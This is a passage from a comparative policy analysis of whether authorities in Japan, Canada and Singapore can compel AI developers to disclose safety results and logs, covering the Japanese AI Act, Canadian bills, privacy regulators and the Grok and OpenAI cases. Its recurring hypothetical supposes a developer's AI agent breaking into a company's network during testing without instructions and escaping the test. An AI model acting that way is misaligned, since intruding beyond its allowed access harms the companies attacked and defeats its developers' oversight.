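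Guidance to an AI developer would be unusual because Article 7 already says that the developer must cooperate. The Cabinet Office could argue that a refusal is unlawful, though not punishable. This accusation might embarrass a large Japanese company with a compliance department, but it would not give officials the documents. Such a general duty also probably could not override the rule that guidance is voluntary.

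### What can still move a company

The Act has no article stating that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations, although Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for legal practitioners, states that it may. Lawyers and journalists also often mention bad publicity as the Act's sanction. The nearest basis for publishing names is Article 16, which lets the government provide information to companies and "other people" and take "other necessary measures".

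Japanese administrative lawyers commonly distinguish between publishing a name to warn people and publishing it as punishment. A warning that a particular app leaks its users' photographs would fit easily within Article 16. Naming a developer only because it had refused to answer questions would be harder to defend, since the Administrative Procedure Act forbids unfavourable treatment for refusing. According to the Diet record of 27 May 2025, when Minoru Kiuchi, then the responsible minister, explained Article 16 to a parliamentary committee, he mentioned investigation, guidance, advice and providing information, but did not mention publishing names.

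A minister can name a company at a press conference without a clause in the law allowing it, as one did with X in January 2026. The effect depends on how much the company cares about its reputation in Japan. A bank that uses AI to assess loans probably cares a great deal, while a foreign laboratory whose customers are mostly elsewhere may not.

Public procurement offers the government something closer to a binding right. The state's own AI platform, Gennai, is available to about 180,000 government employees, and the draft of the second AI Basic Plan (2026) says that careful government purchasing should help make AI trustworthy and transparent across Japanese society. A ministry could write contracts that require suppliers to hand over logs and test results after an incident, and that duty would apply regardless of the AI law. The clause would have to be in the contract before the incident,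 and it wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government.

A company's standing with ministries also matters, especially for Japanese firms. The government plans to subsidise AI models, chips and data centres, and managers at NEC, Sony and the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI sit on its expert panel. Such firms have reason to answer an official letter even if nobody threatens them. The government has less leverage than it had over steel, because nobody needs a licence to develop AI in Japan.

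Japan and the leading foreign developers depend on each other. The government had models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind when its June draft of the second plan described the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and called for closer cooperation with AI developers and foreign agencies, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). A government that hopes to use a company's best model to defend its networks will hesitate to embarrass that company. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, told the expert panel that Japan should be able to switch between models, so that nobody gains much by cutting off its access. Being able to switch would also make it easier for the government to press a developer for answers.

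### Article 16 in use

The Cabinet Office started its first two studies before the Headquarters existed and presented them in September 2025. One covered the AI apps that could produce sexual deepfakes, the harm they were doing and how the images spread. The other covered how companies used AI to hire and evaluate employees.

For the deepfake study, officials looked at about 50 web apps that reportedly could make such images. According to the Cabinet Office's report on the two studies (2025), only a few still could, because the cloud companies hosting the others had suspended them or told them to disable the function for breaking the companies' terms of service. Downloadable software was a bigger problem, because nobody can switch off a program that is already on someone's computer. Officials found at least 10,000 image and video programs online, some of which could make sexual deepfakes,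 with instructions simple enough for secondary-school pupils.

A charity that helps victims said that the targets were increasingly ordinary people rather than celebrities. Reports rose in March and April, probably because people were misusing photographs from school graduation albums. The Cabinet Office admitted that most of these images circulate in closed online groups and that it had probably not seen the full extent of the problem. Research without legal powers is limited in this way, although a power over developers would not have opened those groups either. The most effective sanction in the study came from a cloud company's contract.

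For the hiring study, officials interviewed several leading developers of personnel software and several companies that used it. The developers described measures to keep their systems fair and transparent, and the users said that people made the final decisions. The Cabinet Office found no major problems, but noted that other firms selling AI interview systems might be taking less care. Because the interviews were voluntary, they could miss such firms.

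The government was more confrontational over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X. In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards immediately. Officials had also sent written questions about what X was doing to prevent images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their own likeness, according to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*.

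Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that X had not replied by then. Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing improved. A Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026) adds that the government had asked X to report how it planned to deal with the images, and might issue guidance based on the AI law if it saw no improvement. So the January letter was probably an ordinary request, with formal guidance under Article 16 as the next step. X could legally decline either, so the difference would have mattered little to it.

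Earlier that week, xAI had said that it was disabling Grok's function for making sexualised images of real people, though Onoda said that users could still make them. It is hard to credit Japan's government with the change, because Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, and authorities in Canada, California and the European Union were investigating. Japan is X's largest market outside the United States, which should have given the Cabinet Office about as much commercial leverage as it will ever have over a foreign AI company. X still hadn't answered when Onoda spoke to the press.

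### What the data protection commission can compel

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, has binding powers that the Cabinet Office lacks. It can require a company that handles personal data to submit reports and documents. Its staff can enter the company's premises, question employees and examine records. If the company has broken the data protection law, the commission can recommend that it stop, and can order it to stop if it ignores the recommendation without good reason. In urgent cases, the commission can issue the order without recommending first.

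Under a 2020 amendment, a company that refuses to report, lies or obstructs an inspection risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen, and one that defies an order risks up to 100 million yen (about $670,000 at 150 yen to the dollar). The commission may also publicly announce that a company has disobeyed its order. Because the Diet wrote an explicit publication clause here, it is harder to read one into the AI law.

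The commission's law also covers foreign companies that handle the personal data of people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services to them. The commission can demand a report from such a company, but its inspectors can't enter an office in California without American consent.

The commission's authority over an AI developer covers the personal data in the developer's training material, users' conversations with its product, and the security of both. In June 2023 the commission cautioned OpenAI against collecting sensitive data, such as medical histories, without consent, and told the company to explain in Japanese how it would use personal data, but it did not issue an order. The commission has no authority over whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. If it investigated a leak, it could ask for test results relevant to the leak, but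 the developer could withhold the rest.

A bill to amend the data protection law was before the Diet in 2026. According to the draft Basic Plan, it would let companies share personal data without consent if they use the data only for statistical purposes, which can include AI development. It would also introduce surcharges for violations such as breaking the duties attached to this exception. A surcharge could be a heavier penalty for a large developer than the present fines, but it would punish misuse of data, and the commission would still have no authority over dangerous capabilities.

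### The case for a law without penalties

The government settled on this approach before it drafted the Act. In December 2024 an expert group concluded that regulation should cover only what companies could not be expected to do voluntarily, because too much regulation might hold back innovation. The group also wanted a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information after serious incidents, Jiji Press reported on 26 December 2024. The Act provides that basis, though it only lets the government request the information.

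Officials also argue that Japan already has laws against most of the harms people worry about. Kiuchi told the Diet in 2025 that the government would deal with sexual deepfakes under the criminal code and the laws on child pornography and revenge porn, and use Article 16 for cases that existing law could not easily cover. Onoda compared AI to a knife, which a person can use to cook or to hurt someone. That comparison fits deepfakes, which a person decides to make, much better than it fits an AI agent that breaks into a network without instructions.

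The economic argument has some force too, but only against rules on how to build AI. Japan wants to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, an aim that Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), a Tokyo law firm, highlight in their account of the first Basic Plan. Detailed technical rules could discourage a startup or lead a foreign company to launch its product elsewhere first. But a duty to answer questions after a serious incident would require nothing of most companies in a normal year, and it seems very unlikely to put anyone off using AI.

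Critics on the government's own panel have made a similar point. In April 2026 Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said that Article 16 provides only for voluntary information-gathering and that its effectiveness would become a problem as AI turns into infrastructure. He wanted the government to keep improving the Act as binding law. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, preferred to make more use of the existing text by applying Article 16 quickly against malicious violations of people's rights, according to the minutes of the April meeting.

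Okada's approach is quicker because it needs no legislation. It would work with a company that has not thought about a problem or that worries about its reputation. Ikegai's objection still applies to a company that knows from Article 16 that it can decline.

Industry views differed. Yosuke Okada, head of the AI company ABEJA, said Japan should consider requiring safety mechanisms that rely on AI instead of human supervision. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC warned against duplicate or excessive demands for information, arguing that companies were already improving their own systems and the government could encourage this.

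### The second Basic Plan

The government explains how it intends to use the Act in its Basic Plan. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and began revising it within months, partly because AI agents had advanced so quickly. It approved the second on 14 July 2026, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported. Neither plan imposes duties on developers.

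Several commitments in the July draft could still affect developers:

- the Cabinet Office is to use Article 16 more quickly and flexibly;
- the Headquarters is to collect information on AI risks, incidents and test results from ministries, companies and other countries;
- ministries are to use the safety institute's findings when they revise rules and guidelines;
- the government is to expand advice services for people harmed by AI and encourage companies to handle complaints properly;
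- officials are to keep working on who should be liable when AI causes damage.

The link between testing and rule-making is probably the most useful of these. Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, told the panel in April that the institute should connect companies with the ministries that supervise them. For example, if its testers found a dangerous weakness in an AI agent used in banking, the financial regulator could act under banking law. But the institute would first need access to the agent, and companies can still refuse to give it.

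In the plan, the government also promises to review the AI Act "actively and constantly". This goes further than the Act's own review clause, under which the government is to examine how the law is working and make changes if necessary, with no set date. On 26 June Yutaka Matsuo, the panel's chairman, announced a new working group of specialists on AI regulation because the risks from AI and cyberattacks were growing. Onoda also promised to review the Act, according to the June minutes.

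Seven members of the government's deregulation body, the Council for Regulatory Reform, also added to the pressure. They wrote on 29 June that modernising AI rules should include new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them, and they asked for stronger enforcement so that companies compete on equal terms. In May the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already titled a section of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'".

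All this makes binding duties more likely than they were in 2025. But neither the July draft nor the panel's minutes for April and June include a proposal to let the government demand information from developers and fine those that refuse. That change would help the government most when a developer won't respond. Panel members spent more time on investment, skilled workers and Japan's dependence on foreign models. The public had five days in June to comment on the plan and sent about 9,000 responses. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, suspected that many came from bots.

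### The test case in Japan

If a foreign developer's agent breaks into a Japanese company's network during a test and the developer won't share its safety results or logs, Japan's AI Act applies more easily than Korea's. The Cabinet Office does not have to measure the developer's computation or prove that the model is on the market, because Article 7 covers companies that intend to develop AI products. The developer could object that the Act does not mention conduct abroad, but the Cabinet Office does not need jurisdiction to send a letter requesting the information.

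Officials could open a study under Article 16 because the agent had infringed the company's rights. They could collect evidence from the company, with its consent, and ask Japan's safety institute to help reconstruct the attack. They could then advise the developer to hand over its records and remind it of its duty to cooperate. The Headquarters could also make a request under Article 25. If the developer declined each time, officials would have no further steps to take under the Act.

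The minister could name the developer at a press conference, and ministries that bought its products could check whether their contracts give them a right to the logs. Japan's institute has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, so it would have a contact there if Anthropic were the developer. None of this would help much if the company's lawyers had decided against disclosure because they thought it riskier than staying silent.

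The data protection commission could intervene if the agent had copied personal data. The victim would normally have to report the leak to the commission, which could demand further details from the victim. It would be harder for the commission to demand information from the developer, because the data protection law covers foreign companies only when they handle data in connection with supplying goods or services to people in Japan, and an agent that escapes from a test isn't supplying anyone. The commission would have a better case if the developer had kept the data and sold a service in Japan that used the same model. Even then, the developer could be fined at most 500,000 yen for refusing to report, and the commission could not demand test results unrelated to personal data.

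Japan's police could investigate the break-in under the law against unauthorised computer access. As in Korea, they would have to show that a person intended it, and they would need the help of the developer's home government to obtain logs stored in that country. A cyber defence law that the Diet passed in May 2025 lets the police and the armed forces disable servers used in serious attacks. Disabling a server could stop an agent that was still running, but it would not give the authorities the developer's test results.

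The attacked company might be able to get more evidence from the developer than the government could. It could sue for damages, and a Japanese court could order the developer to produce documents, with exceptions for technical and trade secrets. If the developer is American, the company could also ask a US federal court to order the developer to hand over evidence for the Japanese lawsuit. The judge could refuse or narrow the request, and might forbid the company from sharing the documents with anyone else, including the Cabinet Office.

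## Who can compel an AI developer in Canada?

No Canadian authority has a general power to make an AI developer hand over its safety results. A bill that would have given a minister much of that power lapsed in January 2025 after two and a half years in Parliament. The Privacy Commissioner can summon witnesses, demand records and enter offices, but only to investigate how a company handles personal information. Two bills before Parliament in late 2026 would create a stronger regulator for chatbots and personal data, but neither covers AI agents that break into computers.

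### Officials without a power to use

Canada's institute is part of ISED, the federal industry department, so it could use any powers the minister had over AI developers, but no statute gives the minister any. The Department of Industry Act assigns industry and technology to the minister but does not oblige companies to answer the minister's questions. If officials used an unrelated power, such as one over radio licence holders, to demand an AI model's test results, the developer could ask the Federal Court to quash the demand.

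The government planned the institute around cooperation. When it opened in November 2024, a senior official said Ottawa had not decided which risks to check or whether to seek access to models before release (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister, mentions a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, so the institute has at least one agreement with a developer.

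Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, told Hemmadi that testing takes up startups' time and money. She expected more of them to take part if the tests covered what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, a category left for ministers to define later by regulation. A company responsible for such a system would have had to reduce the system's risks, monitor whether the company's precautions worked and keep records (sections 8 to 10). Section 12 would have required the company to notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to.

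The bill gave the minister a series of powers to enforce these duties:

- order a company to hand over the records it had to keep (section 13);
- order it to hand over additional records if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output (section 14);
- order an audit of a suspected breach, by the company or an independent auditor, at the company's expense (section 15);
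- order the company to fix problems that the audit found (section 16);
- order it to stop using or offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm (section 17).

Under section 30, a company that broke the bill's main duties, or obstructed the minister or an auditor, would have risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Sections 39 and 40 raised the maximum to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the worst conduct, such as releasing a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, if the harm then occurred. Individuals could have gone to prison for these offences. The bill did not give officials power to enter premises, so they would have relied on documents and auditors.

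Section 33 let the minister appoint a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate nearly all these powers to them. The commissioner would therefore have worked in the same department as the institute. Section 34 also let the minister designate analysts to help enforce the law, and the institute's evaluators would have been obvious candidates. The commissioner could have obtained a developer's records and asked the evaluators to assess the quality of the developer's tests.

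This would have given Canada a tester and an enforcer under one minister, which no arrangement in Korea or Japan quite matches. It might also have made developers warier of the institute. Critics separately objected to the commissioner's place in the department, because the minister who would have policed AI companies was also responsible for helping them grow.

The bill had other weaknesses. It defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by individuals, so an attack that hurt only a company might not have counted. The records required of every company could describe its precautions "in general terms", and access to detailed logs would have depended on regulations that nobody had written. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI and clarify the commissioner's role.

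The bill was still in committee when the institute opened. It died about eight weeks later, when Parliament was suspended in January 2025 (AI Governance Tracker, *Bill C-36*), so the commissioner it proposed was never created.

The government's voluntary code for generative AI, issued in September 2023, remained in place. Cohere was among the first companies to sign it. Signatories promise to assess the possible negative effects of their products and to work with researchers on responsible AI, according to Hemmadi. A company that breaks these promises may suffer embarrassment, but the government cannot use the code to fine it or demand the assessment.

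### What the Privacy Commissioner can demand

Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies when a company collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activity. The Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can investigate a complaint from the public or start a case himself if he has reasonable grounds (section 11).

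Section 12.1 of PIPEDA, Canada's private-sector privacy law, gives the Privacy Commissioner the same power as a superior court to summon people, make them give evidence under oath and demand any records he considers necessary to investigate a complaint. He can also enter business premises at a reasonable time, speak to people there in private and copy records. PIPEDA does not require him to get a warrant, but he must satisfy the company's security requirements. Under section 18, he can also audit a company he reasonably believes is breaking the law.

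The privacy commissioner has much less power once he has found a breach. He can publish a report with recommendations or negotiate a compliance agreement, but he cannot order the company to change anything. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*, a law firm's account of privacy reform, describes him as largely an ombudsman. If the company rejects his recommendations, he or the complainant can ask the Federal Court for an order under sections 14 to 16. The court hears the matter afresh, which takes time. The commissioner's office reported on Facebook's handling of personal data in April 2019, but the Federal Court of Appeal did not rule in its favour until September 2024.

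Section 28 of PIPEDA allows a fine of up to C$100,000 for obstructing an investigation. That is about 100 million won, more than three times the highest fine under Korea's AI Basic Act, but still trivial for a large developer. Prosecutors have to bring the case and prove that the company knowingly obstructed the commissioner.

Some provinces have stronger regulators. Quebec's privacy commission can issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, and courts can impose larger fines for offences. The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta can also issue orders. Ontario has no general private-sector privacy law and relies on PIPEDA, so a developer may face more legal pressure if its agent takes personal data in Montreal than in Toronto.

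### The OpenAI and Grok investigations

The federal commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. Regulators from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined him. They examined how OpenAI had obtained the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and whether it had complied with federal and provincial privacy law.

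The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026, more than three years later. By then OpenAI had long since replaced both models. According to a release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the regulators found, among other problems, that OpenAI lacked accountability for the personal information under its control. During the investigation, OpenAI sharply reduced the personal and sensitive information it used to train new models, and it promised to better explain to Canadians the implications of using ChatGPT.

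A regulator that cannot issue orders helped change how one of the world's largest developers trains its models, a better result than the law's small penalties would suggest. The provincial regulators' stronger powers may have contributed, and OpenAI was under similar pressure in Europe. But the investigation dealt with personal information. What the regulators learned about the models was useful mainly for protecting privacy, and they had no mandate to ask whether GPT-4 could help someone build a weapon.

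In February 2025, Dufresne opened an investigation into the social network X's use of Canadians' personal information to train AI. He widened it in January 2026 to cover xAI and the sexualised images that people were making of others with Grok. Japan's Cabinet Office responded to the same scandal with a letter that X could ignore. Dufresne could demand records, because an image of an identifiable person is personal information, but neither he nor Japan's government could order X to switch the function off.

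### OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying conversations, but had not told the police. She got around the ban with a second account. PIPEDA allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but it did not require OpenAI to call the police.

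Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), Solomon said that Altman had agreed to:

- send the government a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify dangerous users;
- set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police;
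- direct people in distress to local services;
- apply the company's new reporting standards to cases it had already flagged, and tell the police about any it should have reported;
- consider how to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviews serious cases.

These concessions were useful, but it is unclear how many of them Solomon obtained. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that they closely resembled promises OpenAI had made in a letter the week before. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm the promise to review old cases. OpenAI had not shared the shooter's conversations with the Canadian government, although the RCMP was investigating.

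Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. On 10 April he announced that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). He also said he had warned the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down".

On 30 April, Solomon said that the process was not finished. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported that the institute was still settling what it would get from OpenAI, including sensitive information about the company's algorithms. Solomon complained that the government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold", meaning how OpenAI decides that a conversation is serious enough to report. He said ministers had to see the information before they could regulate.

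This gave OpenAI some influence over the timetable, because the government wanted the company's information before deciding on rules but had no rules requiring the company to provide it. Canada's institute had to negotiate, even though the country had an unusually strong moral case for an answer that spring.

In March, British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI. A coroner can summon witnesses and documents, though a company in California is harder to compel than one in Vancouver. An inquest can establish what happened in one case, but it doesn't give anyone continuing oversight of the company.

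### Bill C-34: a regulator for chatbots

On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers over large AI chatbot services. At the end of April the government had not decided whether its planned online harms law would cover chatbots. The bill is best known for its proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

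The first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service partly by its ability to simulate a lasting human-like relationship with a user. The service must also be publicly accessible in Canada. The law would apply to a service that reaches a user threshold set by regulation, or that the cabinet designates because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada (section 7).

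Operators would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates any of seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence and material that encourages children to harm themselves. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans (section 51). Operators would also have to prevent chatbot behaviour such as posing as a doctor or manipulating users to keep them emotionally attached.

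Section 58 addresses Solomon's complaint about the black box. Each operator would have to give the commission a digital safety plan containing its risk assessments, its evidence on whether its precautions work and a summary of its research on harmful behaviour. Operators would also have to explain any criteria they use to decide when to alert the police, and report how often they have done so. They could leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version, but the commission's copy would have to include them.

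The bill is less strict about notifying the police. Section 17 requires the commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. An operator could depart from a guideline without automatically breaking the law.

The commission's powers to check compliance are much firmer. It could summon people and compel them to produce documents to the same extent as a superior court (section 73). Its inspectors could enter a place with the occupant's consent or a warrant, and use computers there to examine and copy information (sections 78 and 79). The bill treats remote access to a place as entry, which could help when records are on a server. An inspector could also bring anyone needed for the work, such as an evaluator from Canada's institute.

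The commission could issue compliance orders under section 81. Administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the most serious offences could reach C$20 million or 5 per cent, according to DLA Piper (2026). For a developer with global revenue of US$20 billion, the maximum administrative penalty would be US$600 million.

The bill was still far from becoming law in late November. The House of Commons debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. After the committee, the bill must pass its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). The government would then decide when to bring it into force.

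Much of the dispute is over how much the bill leaves undecided. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that it leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), he rejected as implausible one MP's defence that settling them all in the bill would have made it 1,500 pages long. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee on 24 November that the bill gives the government and the new regulator "sweeping powers", according to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, ‘shadow banning’* (2026). The association asked Parliament to make the regulator more independent and require its members to have expertise in free expression and privacy.

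Supporters worry more about delay. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a Toronto paediatrician, told the committee that AI chatbots had given children detailed advice on swallowing large numbers of pills. Her evidence is a good argument for the duties on chatbots, which an operator could meet before Parliament settles the argument about age limits.

### Bill C-36 and the police access bill

Five days after Bill C-34, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the federal government's third attempt since 2020 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. He presented privacy as a basis for public trust in AI and a core part of the government's "AI for All" strategy, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The bill has rules on automated decisions, but the government did not revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act or replace it with another general AI law.

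For developers, the most important change in Bill C-36 is enforcement. A Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, responsible for both online safety and private-sector privacy, could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue. Certain offences would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent. The bill was at second reading in the House on 16 November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026).

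The present Privacy Commissioner would keep only his oversight of federal agencies. JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) reported a concern that a single cabinet-appointed member could make decisions for the new commission. Parliament, by contrast, approves the Privacy Commissioner's appointment. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reported Geist's estimate that the law would not take effect until about 2030.

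| Law or bill | What it covers | Can officials issue binding orders? | Highest fine for a company | Stage in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Intelligence and Data Act** | High-impact AI systems | Yes, as drafted | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| **PIPEDA** | Personal information in commercial activity | No | C$100,000 | In force |
| **Bill C-34** | Social media, chatbots and some other online services | Yes | C$20 million or 5% of global revenue | House committee |
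| **Bill C-36** | Personal information in commercial activity | Yes | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | Second reading in the House |

A bill on police access to data was closer to becoming law. It would require providers of electronic services to keep more metadata, such as records of who contacted whom and when, and make that metadata easier for police and intelligence agents to obtain. It would also let officials demand some information without a warrant. The House had approved the bill, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November to protect companies' defences against cyberattacks, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026).

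The government said that Canada was the only G7 member without such a law. More than 20 civil society groups called the bill "an impending catastrophe", and technology companies warned that they might withdraw some services. For AI safety, the bill would mainly help police trace a person who used a chatbot to plan a crime. It would be much less useful for finding out what a developer's own tests had shown about a model.

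### The test case in Canada

If a foreign developer's AI agent broke into a Canadian company's network and the developer refused to hand over its records, Canada's institute and Solomon could each write to the developer. Altman's call with Solomon suggests that a prominent company would at least talk to him. But the developer could lawfully refuse them both.

The Privacy Commissioner could intervene if the agent had accessed or copied personal information, such as the company's customer records. The company would have to report the breach to him if it created a real risk of significant harm to the people concerned (section 10.1), and he could then open a case against the developer. PIPEDA contains little about foreign companies, but Canadian courts apply it if the matter has a real and substantial connection to Canada. There is a good argument that a break-in at a Canadian company meets that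 test. The developer might respond that testing an agent is not commercial activity, but that defence would be weak if the developer planned to sell the product it was testing.

PIPEDA therefore fits the test case better than Japan's data protection law. The commissioner could demand the logs to find out what data the agent took. He could probably also demand tests of whether the agent respected access limits, because these would show whether the developer had foreseen the problem. He would have no good reason to demand tests of the agent's knowledge of biological weapons.

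If the developer ignored the demand, the commissioner would have to enforce it against a company abroad. He could visit a Canadian office, but the logs would probably be elsewhere. Prosecutors could seek a fine of at most C$100,000. Quebec's regulator could threaten a heavier penalty if people in Quebec were affected. If the agent took only source code or business plans, none of the privacy regulators would have grounds to act.

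The RCMP could investigate the intrusion regardless of what data the agent took. Unauthorised use of a computer is a crime under section 342.1 of the Criminal Code, but prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving intent as in Korea and Japan. Police can ask a judge for a production order, which requires a person or company to hand over documents. In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed such an order against Craigslist, an American website with no office in the province, because it did business there online. The ruling would help police get an order against a developer that sells its services in Canada, although they might still need American help to enforce it.

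Bill C-34 would add little even if Parliament passed it unchanged. The commission could demand documents only to check whether an operator had met its duties under the Act, and those duties concern services available to the public in Canada, so they would not cover an unreleased agent. The cabinet or the commission could perhaps add hacking to the list of harmful behaviour by regulation, but the resulting duty would still apply only to regulated chatbots. Bill C-36 would make it far more expensive to defy a privacy regulator, but only in cases about personal information.

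The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have come closest to giving the minister power to compel the developer, but it might not have been enough in this case. The minister would have needed to show that the agent was a high-impact system and, to rely on the duty to report incidents, that its use had harmed individuals. If those conditions held, the minister could have ordered the developer to produce records and pay for an audit. Solomon had no such powers in 2026 and could only make a request.

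## Who can compel an AI developer in Singapore?

Singapore has no law that requires AI developers to test their models or report the results. Its Commissioner of Cybersecurity can demand documents from anyone after a computer break-in, even if an AI agent did it and nobody intended it. This power suits the test case better than any in Korea, Japan or Canada, but the fine for refusing is very small and the power may not apply to companies abroad.

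### The university tests and IMDA regulates

The Digital Trust Centre at NTU does the Singapore AI Safety Institute's technical work, and the institute's *About Us* page names IMDA as its "overall government agency". The institute recently studied, with Canada's institute, whether language models grade answers consistently in different languages. It has also researched whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. None of this work requires legal powers. The institute kept the same form in 2026, and the government announced no plan to give it a statute or powers of its own.

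IMDA has many powers, but Parliament wrote none of them for AI safety. It regulates telecoms and media, and it is also the country's privacy regulator, because section 5 of the data protection law designates it as the Personal Data Protection Commission (*Personal Data Protection Act 2012 Part 2*, on the legal database LawPlayer). The government also set up the new Online Safety Commission under IMDA, according to Mothership's *New online safety commission* (2025).

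In October 2026, Parliament also passed a law under which IMDA will license large data centres and cloud providers. It covers cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore over three years. The maximum penalty for most breaches is the higher of S$1 million or 10 per cent of the licensee's turnover in Singapore (CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*). Google could fall under this law because it develops models and also sells cloud services. But the licence concerns the security and resilience of the cloud service, so IMDA could not use it to ask whether a Google model can plan a cyberattack.

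The same limit applies to IMDA's other roles. If an official used data protection powers to get a model's hacking test scores for the institute, the powers would be used for the wrong purpose, and the developer could ask the High Court to quash the demand.

### Voluntary frameworks for AI

All of IMDA's AI-specific rules are voluntary. IMDA published its first Model AI Governance Framework, a guide to using AI responsibly, before the current generation of chatbots existed, and later added one for generative AI. The government launched a third, for AI agents, on 22 January 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA updated it in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

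The framework for agents recommends limiting what an agent can access, requiring human approval for riskier actions, testing the agent before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. A developer that followed this advice would be less likely to end up in the test case. But Tay's *Artificial Intelligence Comparative Guide* (2025) explains that the earlier frameworks are not legally binding, and Chan's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes compliance with the newest one as voluntary too. Chan adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is also mainly for organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, so it is not really aimed at a foreign laboratory testing an unreleased model.

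AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to test their own AI systems, is also voluntary. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* says that organisations are "welcome" to pilot it. Companies have no duty to show IMDA their results.

Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked whether this will change. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked how the government intended to audit AI models for compliance with its framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing, and did not describe any audits. In August he asked about moving from voluntary to mandatory requirements for AI agents whose mistakes could have serious consequences. MDDI referred him to its July answer to another member, in which it promised to keep studying the question.

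### Four laws that could reach a developer

Four statutes give officials binding powers that might apply to an AI developer. Each covers one kind of problem.

| | Personal Data Protection Act | Cybersecurity Act | Online Criminal Harms Act | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
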